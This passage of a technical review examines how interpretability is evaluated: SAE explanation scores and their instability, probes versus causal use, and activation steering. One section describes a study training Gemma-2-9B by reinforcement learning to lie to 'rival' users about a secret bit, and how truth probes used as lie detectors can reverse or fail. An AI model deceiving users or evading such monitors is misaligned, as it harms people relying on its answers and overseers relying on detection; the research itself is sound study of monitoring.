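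A small increase in a high balanced score can mean a large increase in precision. If the judge rejected 99.9% of non-activating texts instead of 90%, the balanced score would rise only from 0.90 to 0.95, but precision on the 1% latent would rise from 8% to 90%. Test sets are often too small to distinguish these cases. Paulo and colleagues used 100 non-activating texts per latent. A judge that makes no mistakes on 100 such texts could still have a true error rate of up to 3% on them, which would leave precision at about 23%.

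Balanced sets are still useful for comparing two descriptions of the same latent or discarding bad ones with little compute. A researcher who knows how often the latent is active can also correct for the sampling, as in the table. But a detection score of 0.90 does not mean that the latent is active 90% of the time when the description applies.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found this kind of gap in the GPT-2 descriptions. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. To measure precision, they generated texts that fit the description and checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they took existing texts and used a model to label those containing the concept. Even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained,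 precision was only 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted activations did not occur. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the mismatch between these results and the original high scores to top-and-random sampling.

Combining the two kinds of text was sensible. Generated texts come already labeled as positives, but researchers often treat all other texts as negatives even though some contain the concept. The resulting concept vector is missing some positive labels, and a metric that doesn't penalize missing labels also won't penalize descriptions that are too narrow.

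### Whether the scores repeat

A good metric on a fair sample could still give a different answer each time. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active latents in each experiment. They then changed one thing at a time:

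- the corpus (a general training mix called the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub)
- the draw, meaning which ten texts they happened to sample from the 100 that activated the latent most
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description, using three paraphrases with the same meaning
- the SAE architecture, with three designs

Researchers often use explanation scores to decide which SAE design is more interpretable, so ideally the last change would matter most. The table shows the percentage of variance each source accounted for, with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it.

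| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

These figures are approximate, and the paper's main text gives somewhat different ones in places (for example, 59% instead of 50% for the draw in simulation on Pythia), though the overall pattern is the same. Each row adds up to about 100, so it compares the five sources only with one another and leaves out how much the latents themselves differ. Corpus and draw have the largest shares in most rows. Architecture has a tiny share everywhere except in detection on Apertus, where it matters more than the explainer or the wording.

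To measure whether a latent keeps its score, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents is how much the same latent's score varies when the conditions change. An ICC of 1 means that each latent gets the same score every time, and an ICC of 0 means that one score gives no information about the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The paper follows the convention that values under 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good.

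| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Purity | 0.12 / 0.11 | −0.01 / −0.08 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores change little when only the wording of the description changes, which suggests that the judge responds to its meaning. The scores vary a lot when the sampled texts change. For latent 2208, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that the descriptions agree therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

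The instability matters most when selecting particular latents, such as the ten most interpretable ones for a closer look. For simulation, detection and purity, the top-ten lists from two draws overlapped about as much as two random selections would, or less.

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret. A latent that responds to program code may correctly receive a high score on GitHub and a low one on Wikipedia, and van der Ben and colleagues say that such differences may be real properties of the latents. They doubt that this explains everything, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. It also can't explain differences between random draws of ten texts, because a new draw doesn't change how interpretable a latent is.

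Some of the results may be specific to this set-up. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Random variation in the texts sampled for each latent should mostly average out over more than 200 latents, so something else probably changed between draws too. The paper's simulation prompt is also written to get one number per text, although simulation is defined per token. Fuzzing averaged only 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia in every condition that van der Ben and colleagues list for corpus, draw and explainer, which is barely above chance and leaves little signal to repeat. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed with human raters better than any other score, so the low scores here may reflect this version of fuzzing more than the method itself.

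The paper used one judge and one layer per model, and it does not claim that the results hold for other judges, layers or architectures. It tests reliability, not validity. It recommends scoring the same latents on several draws before comparing SAEs, and reporting the ICC or the overlap between the top latents. The extra scoring is worth doing because it can help prevent a wrong conclusion about which SAE is better.

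### What a perfect score leaves open

Even if all these problems were solved, and a judge with a short description could predict a unit's activation exactly on every token of every text, the researcher would know which inputs activate the unit but not what the activation does. The researcher therefore could not tell a unit like *h*₁ in the three-unit network from one like *h*₃. OpenAI gives an example for language models. A neuron that activates on full stops might be causing later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. "Full stops" describes the neuron equally well in both cases.

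Bills and colleagues did propose a score that involves the output. Atkinson and Feucht describe this ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the judge's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (average change with predicted activations) / (average change with the mean activation)

The changes are distances between next-token probability distributions. A score of 1 means replacing the real activations with the predictions leaves the output unchanged, and 0 means the predictions do no better than a constant. This score is stricter than correlation about errors that affect the output, and other errors don't lower it. It required too much computation to use widely, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they considered a reasonable proxy.

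Even the ablation score doesn't identify a neuron's role, because perfect predictions score 1 for both the capital-letter neuron and the sentence counter. For a unit like *h*₁, both changes are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined.

Huang and colleagues checked when the neurons activate and also intervened on them to test whether they carry the described concept to the output. The neurons whose descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had little or no causal effect. Wang and colleagues studied the wider question of whether explanation scores predict steering and found only a weak link across 90 SAEs.

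A latent can also have a low explanation score but a recognizable effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of just 0.6. No simple description fitted the texts that activated it, but activating it made the model produce words associated with reputation.

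## Probe accuracy: what can be read out is not always used

To compute an explanation score, a researcher starts from a unit and tests a description of it. Probing starts instead from a label, such as "favourable review" or "true statement", and the researcher trains a classifier to find a combination of activations that predicts it.

### Training and scoring a probe

For a yes/no label, a linear probe turns an activation *h* into a probability:

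*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, *b* is an offset, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over all examples of −log *p* when the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when the label is 0. The loss on an example is 0.11 if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. If there are more than two labels, each has its own row of weights.

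Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples for which the probe gives the correct label the highest probability. It can mislead when one label is rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and patched each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which patches would produce the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of the patches did, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right 83% of the time.

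They therefore reported AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used to score descriptions. A probe that always predicts failure has an AUROC of 0.5, and theirs averaged 0.84. AUROC depends only on how positive examples rank against negative ones. A probe can rank every example correctly and still have an accuracy of 50% if all its scores fall on the same side of the threshold. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards.

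### Present, accessible or used

Suppose a probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 activations with 95% accuracy. A reader might conclude that the activations contain information about sentiment, that the model has made this information easy to read out, or that the model uses it.

Presence is the weakest of these claims, and it is nearly guaranteed, because the model computes its activations from text that already contains the sentiment. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a linear probe can also fail even when the information is present. For example, if the label is 1 exactly when two numbers in the activation have opposite signs, no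 linear probe on those two numbers can be right on every input.

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, so high accuracy shows that the information is available in a simple form. But the model's processing may have contributed little to that form, since a linear probe given only a list of the words in a review can also predict its sentiment fairly well. To support a claim that the model has organized the information, researchers need to compare the probe's accuracy with that of a similar probe trained on the input alone.

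In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four language models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict, from the activations at the end of one event, what kind of change later events would bring. The probes beat a constant guess for at least four events ahead. The researchers also trained the same kind of classifier on embeddings of the story so far (lists of numbers that a separate model computes from the text). The probes on activations were significantly better than these classifiers only for the very next event. So the activations contain information about events further ahead, but there is no good evidence that this information is easier to read from the activations than from the text.

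We need an intervention to establish the third claim, that the model uses the information. Even perfect probe accuracy is not enough, as the example of unit *h*₁ in the three-unit network showed.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn the task. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. They built a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence, in both training and test data. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its activation and have learned its tag.

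Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The results below are for ELMo, a 2018 language model, and for untrained layers placed on top of ELMo's word vectors.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
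| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On ELMo's first layer, replacing the linear probe with one that has 1,000 hidden units raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the larger probe is mainly better at memorizing. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with the real ones (92.3%). Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units did help and barely reduced accuracy.

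Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes predict parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the second barely outperforms untrained layers. But probes also score lower on random tags when they use the second layer, which shows that words are harder to identify from it. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the second-layer probe relies less on word identity and more on something ELMo learned about grammar.

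That conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the numbers, because a control accuracy of 92.8% shows only that a probe could have reached a good score by memorizing. The control task also differs from real tagging in a way that favours memorizing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example of "love", which is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others but has one fixed label in any control task, so the best possible model for such a task is a lookup table. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that extracts the labels by prompting the model instead of attaching a classifier reached 74.48% on random tags. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in that study, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. Control tasks give a good reason to prefer a small probe to a large one when both are equally accurate, but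 they are a poor basis for ranking very different methods. Because they never change the model, they also can't show whether it uses the information a probe reads out.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses decodable information by removing it and measuring how the model's predictions changed. They studied BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. Their removal method trains a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, then deletes from the activations every direction the classifier uses. It trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats the process until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicts words from the cleaned activations.

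Deleting hundreds of directions could harm any model, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results at BERT's last layer when the words are visible in the input. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
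|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. The probe for phrase starts is 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, yet removing that information doesn't make word prediction worse. The named-entity probe beats the same kind of baseline by only 7 points, but removing named-entity information lowers word-prediction accuracy by 11 points.

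Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal. They print the rank correlation as 8.5, evidently a percentage, but the figures in their table give −0.09 between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction (p = 0.87). This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because six properties are too few to rule out even a strong correlation and raw accuracy is inflated for labels that are easy to guess. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label raises the correlation to 0.77. The case against inferring use from accuracy therefore rests on the phrase boundaries, which are a clear exception and sufficient to show that the inference can fail.

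"Unused" here means unused from the last layer onwards. Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and removed information about phrase boundaries from earlier layers. Removal had its largest effects around layers 5 to 7, so the model may no longer use this information by the last layer. In the same setting, removing coarse part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. The layer where a probe works best is therefore not a reliable guide to where the model uses the information.

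The removal method can delete too much. For grammatical relations, it deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting that many at random was almost as destructive. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of them, so those two gave no evidence that BERT uses the targeted information. The paper then tested two more precise methods that delete only one direction per label, which meant 12 for coarse part of speech instead of hundreds. Random removal of this size left word prediction accuracy at about 94%, while targeted removal lowered it to 87% or 90% for coarse part of speech, depending on the method, and to 65% or 71% for fine. BERT therefore does use part of speech,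 but much less than the original figure of 62% for the coarse tags suggested.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest phrase boundaries because the data were not available. Deleting too much is less of a worry for phrase boundaries, since it should have made the model worse, and the model did not get worse. The methods may still have deleted too little, because they all remove only what a linear classifier can read. The model could still use the same information in a non-linear form.

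### Why a probe's weights can point away from the signal

Even when a model uses the information a probe reads, the probe's weight vector may not show where that information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why this happens with classifiers trained on brain recordings, and the same argument applies to model activations.

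Take two units. The first holds a signal *s* plus a disturbance *d*, and the second holds only the disturbance:

*x*₁ = *s* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

Suppose one unit's activation is *x*₁ = *s* + *d* and another's is *x*₂ = *d*, where the signal *s* is +1 or −1, the disturbance *d* is +3 or −3, and all four combinations are equally likely. A threshold on *x*₁ alone is right at most 75% of the time, because the disturbance is larger than the signal. The second unit alone carries no information about *s*. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*, so a probe with weights (1, −1) is always right. It puts half of its weight on the second unit to cancel the disturbance.

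A unit that carries no information about the class on its own can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have average activations of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first unit's average differs between them. Within each class, the units have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier multiplies the difference between the averages by the inverse of this covariance matrix, which gives weights proportional to (1, 2). This classifier is 99% accurate, compared with 93% for the first unit alone.

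Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that best extract a signal, from an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each unit. Multiplying a linear probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern. In the second example, the result is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first unit. With two classes, the difference between the class averages points in the same direction as the pattern and is simpler to compute.

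The same mismatch occurs in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that their probes' weights did not point along the difference between the classes, so they built the directions for their interventions from averages instead.

A probe's weights can also change a lot while its accuracy barely changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for true and false statements with four strengths of penalty on its weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. But the 30 SAE latents that mattered most according to the weights with no penalty had an overlap (IoU) of just 0.07 with the top 30 under the strongest penalty. A list of "the latents the probe relies on" from one of these fits would therefore reflect the penalty as much as the model.

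### Splitting a truth probe into SAE latents

Tiwari and colleagues therefore ran their main experiment on a different probe, whose direction does not depend on such a setting. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to give the wrong answer ("True" or "False") for each, and recorded its activations at layer 20 just before it answered. Their truth direction *w* separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They wanted to know whether the SAE latents most closely aligned with this direction are the ones that affect the model's answer.

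They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by alignment and by sensitivity. Alignment is the absolute value of *w*·*dᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the latent's decoder column. Sensitivity is how quickly the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes as the latent's activation changes. Twelve latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the rankings are related, but only weakly.

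Next they ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how often the answer flipped. They also measured how far each ablation moved the probe's score, relative to the score's normal size.

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
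| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The best-aligned latents moved the probe's score three times as far as the latents that ranked high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. The model always gave a valid "True" or "False", so the flips were not caused by the model breaking down.

The title of the paper suggests a more general conclusion than these results support. Deleting the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe found something that affects behaviour. The attempt to identify the important latents from the probe's geometry alone failed. A simple cause is that alignment leaves out how active a latent is. Each latent contributes its activation times its alignment to the probe's score, so a latent with an alignment of 0.9 that is never active contributes nothing, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 10 contributes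 2. When Tiwari and colleagues chose latents by their actual contributions, they got the largest effect on both the probe and the answers. Noise cancelling does not explain the failure, because they obtained the direction by regressing the activations on the labels, which gives a pattern and not a filter.

In a run of 800 statements, ablating the latents high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. These latents push the model towards saying "True", which is very different from a mechanism for deception. The main results cover one model, one layer and one SAE.

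Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation by tracing the computation backwards. They used transcoders, which are related to SAEs but approximate an MLP layer's computation, to find which latents contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latents that contribute only to a toxicity probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Ablating those that contribute only to the next token changed it every time and left the probe's average score at 102. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe-only latents changed the next token in 25% of cases.

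A model might need to represent toxicity without showing it in the next token. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message and then continues neutrally. The next token is a narrow measure of use, though, because the same latents could affect what the model writes a sentence later.

### Detectors and the data they meet

A probe used only as a detector, for example to flag toxic text or false statements, does not have to read something the model uses. Haufe and colleagues compare a surgeon, who has to know which part of the brain produces a function before cutting, with the designer of a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals. The designer needs accurate decoding, and weights that cancel noise help with that. A detector does have to stay accurate on the data it is used on, which may differ from the data it was trained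 and tested on.

Probes normally perform somewhat worse on tasks unlike the ones they were trained on. The probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on Llama had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type, and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. A probe can fail more badly when two labels coincide throughout its training data.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced it with a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite answer.

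| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who wants a lie detector might train a truth probe on conversations where the model is honest, which here means the ally rows. In those rows the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. The training data are the same whichever of the two the researcher intends as the label, so they cannot determine which one the probe will follow on the rival rows.

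Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, truth probes trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. On rivals the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the secret bit, and reversing the labels turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so the same probes have an average AUROC of 0.994 as detectors of the prescribed answer. The low score is therefore not good evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. When Jayabahu trained probes on allies and rivals together, so that the secret bit and the prescribed answer sometimes differed, the AUROC for the secret bit was 1.000.

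The mixed training set was also about twice as large, so some of the improvement could come from the extra examples. Even so, a linear probe could recover the bit from activations where the other probe's result suggested it was gone. Aliasing also does not always reverse a probe. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on allies alone scored 0.815 and 0.969.

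Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of system prompts that told it, in different words, to deceive rivals. For one of these prompts, Jayabahu compared a probe retrained on that prompt's ally conversations with a probe carried over from a reference prompt. Both had 100% accuracy on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the carried-over probe 0.986, a problem that ordinary validation did not reveal. Across 14 prompts, AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the retrained probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the carried-over probe, so most of the apparent difference between the prompts came from retraining. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting the score of one fixed probe alongside those of retrained ones.

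The prompt states the bit, so the successful probes may have read a leftover copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that made the model infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues under a stated rule. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of user could read a stated bit by layer 4. For the inferred bit, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and only later reached 1.000. Every prompt determined the bit from the start, so the layers differed in how accessible it was. This is good evidence that the model's own processing made the bit readable, although a probe trained on the stated bit transferred poorly to the inferred one, with an AUROC as low as 0.282.

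Even the successful probes do not show that the model uses the information they read out, and Jayabahu found that the probes' directions work poorly as steering vectors. This hardly matters for detection. The harder problem is that the remedy needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, and a developer monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may not have any.

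## Steering success, and whether explanations or probes predict it

Jayabahu's accurate probes made poor steering vectors, but many researchers assume that a direction that detects a concept accurately will also steer the model effectively. When a probe is accurate, or a latent has a convincing description, they use its direction to change the model's behavior. To test that assumption, we need a measure of steering success that gives a broken model a low score.

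### Activation addition and the AxBench score

The usual way to steer a model is activation addition, which adds a vector *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to an activation. The result depends on α as much as on *v*. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered a Gemma 2 model with a latent associated with hair while it continued the words "She saw a". At a moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it wrote "hair" over and over. The second text would score higher on a count of hair-related words.

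Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark that penalizes this kind of output. It covers 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the researchers steer the model while it responds to ten general instructions. A language model then gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- concept (*C*): how well the response incorporates the concept
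- instruction (*I*): how well it relates to the instruction
- fluency (*F*): how fluent it is

The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero:

score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 score 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for three ratings of 1, so an average score of 0.1 across responses means that at least 90% of them scored zero.

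Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for each concept. They pick the strength with the best score on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five. Using the same instructions for both steps would inflate the reported score, because the best of 14 noisy averages tends to be high partly by chance. They also find that raising the strength lowers the instruction rating for every method.

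A high score shows that adding the vector is sufficient to produce the concept on these prompts. The model may normally produce the concept another way, because the vector could be acting through a dormant pathway, like *h*₂ in the three-unit network.

### Checks on a steering result

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so researchers compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) switched Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese by adding a steering vector at layer 18. With that vector, 99.4% of the generated characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length.

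The number of random directions limits how strong this evidence can be. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) found that an empathy direction had a larger effect than any of the 12 random directions tried. With 12 comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 0.077, so Jisun treats the result as descriptive support only.

The output also has to stay coherent. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted the effect of an ablation only if the model still answered "True" or "False". Free text needs a broader rule, so in *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) discarded outputs that had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or were extremely improbable under the unsteered model. In their experiments at layer 20, about 24% of outputs failed these checks. Reporting this share is useful because a steering strength that makes most outputs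 incoherent can otherwise look good on the few that remain.

Prompting is a natural baseline for steering, because anyone who wants a model to write about a concept can ask it to. On AxBench, prompting outperformed every steering method. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested interventions with 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics such as coffee, chess and snow. The interventions often damaged coherence and did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. Even if it is unfair, doing worse than a prompt is a good reason not to use a vector for control, though it is no evidence that the vector lacks a causal effect.

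A null result needs a positive control, which tests whether the experiment could have detected an effect. Jisun also steered three models towards cognitive empathy, meaning replies that show an understanding of the other person's situation, and the scores stayed flat. Jisun then gave the scoring classifier 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how much understanding they showed, and it couldn't reliably tell them apart. Jisun therefore concluded that the effect of steering was unmeasurable, which is a much weaker claim than saying that steering had failed.

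The intervention can also fail to reach the output. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports sensible checks for this. Adding a direction at zero strength reproduced the normal text exactly, and at higher strengths the effect grew and lasted for about 32 tokens. After these checks, the author tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including a probe's weights and the difference between the average activations on successful and unsuccessful answers. All seven changed the outputs, but none changed them as intended, although the evaluations were small.

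### Detection and steering on AxBench

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects the same concepts in labelled texts, so AxBench allows a direct comparison of detection with steering. The table gives averages over the four sites.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
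| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe detects concepts almost as well as any method in the table, but at most 9.8% of the responses it steered can have scored above zero. The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because both methods use the same 144 labelled texts and the same steering formula, with the strength tuned separately for each. They detect concepts equally well, but the difference between class averages has more than twice the steering score of the other method.

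The two SAE rows also show that detection can improve without steering improving. AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents with descriptions written by a language model, so each concept comes with a latent labelled for it. Wu and colleagues first used that latent, then replaced it with whichever latent best detected the concept in the training texts. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while steering fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157.

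Readers can also easily mistake detection scores on AxBench for evidence about the model. A classifier that only counts the words in each text, without using activations, scores 0.914, and the latent chosen by detection scores barely higher. High accuracy on this task can come from features of the text that play no part in how the model would write about the concept.

Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1, which uses a single direction per concept, for both detection and steering. It is among the best detectors and has by far the highest steering score of any direction in the table, so one direction can do both well. But there is no particular reason to expect a direction trained only for detection to steer well.

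### Why the best detector is often a poor steering vector

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) introduced the term predict/control discrepancy for cases where the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best vector for steering it. One cause is that a probe can use anything that correlates with the label. The paper suggests the discrepancy could also arise if a model stores, at each token, a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. If a toxic word comes just before a harmless one, a probe trained at the harmless word would learn to recognize the transformed copy, which could differ from the vector that makes the model write toxic text.

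Noise cancelling is another cause, and it can be calculated. As Haufe and colleagues showed, a probe's weights are a filter for extracting a signal, while the difference between class averages shows where the signal is. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connected the two with a family of directions:

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is zero, *w* is the direction that separates the classes best. As λ grows, the correction for covariance weakens and *w* approaches Δμ.

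A two-unit example from Haufe and colleagues illustrates this effect. Only the first unit's average differs between the classes. With their numbers, the formula gives a direction proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30). The accuracies below assume normally distributed activations.

| λ | Direction | Detection accuracy | Change in the first unit per step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 99% | 0.45 |
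| 0.585 | (1, 0.41) | 95% | 0.93 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 93% | 1 |

Suppose the label computed by later layers depends only on the first unit. Steering with the best detector then mostly moves the second unit, which doesn't affect the label. The difference between averages is a worse detector, but steering with it moves only the first unit.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the family on truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different developers, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Equal-length vectors can disrupt a model by very different amounts, so the researchers compared the directions' steering effects at the same level of side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

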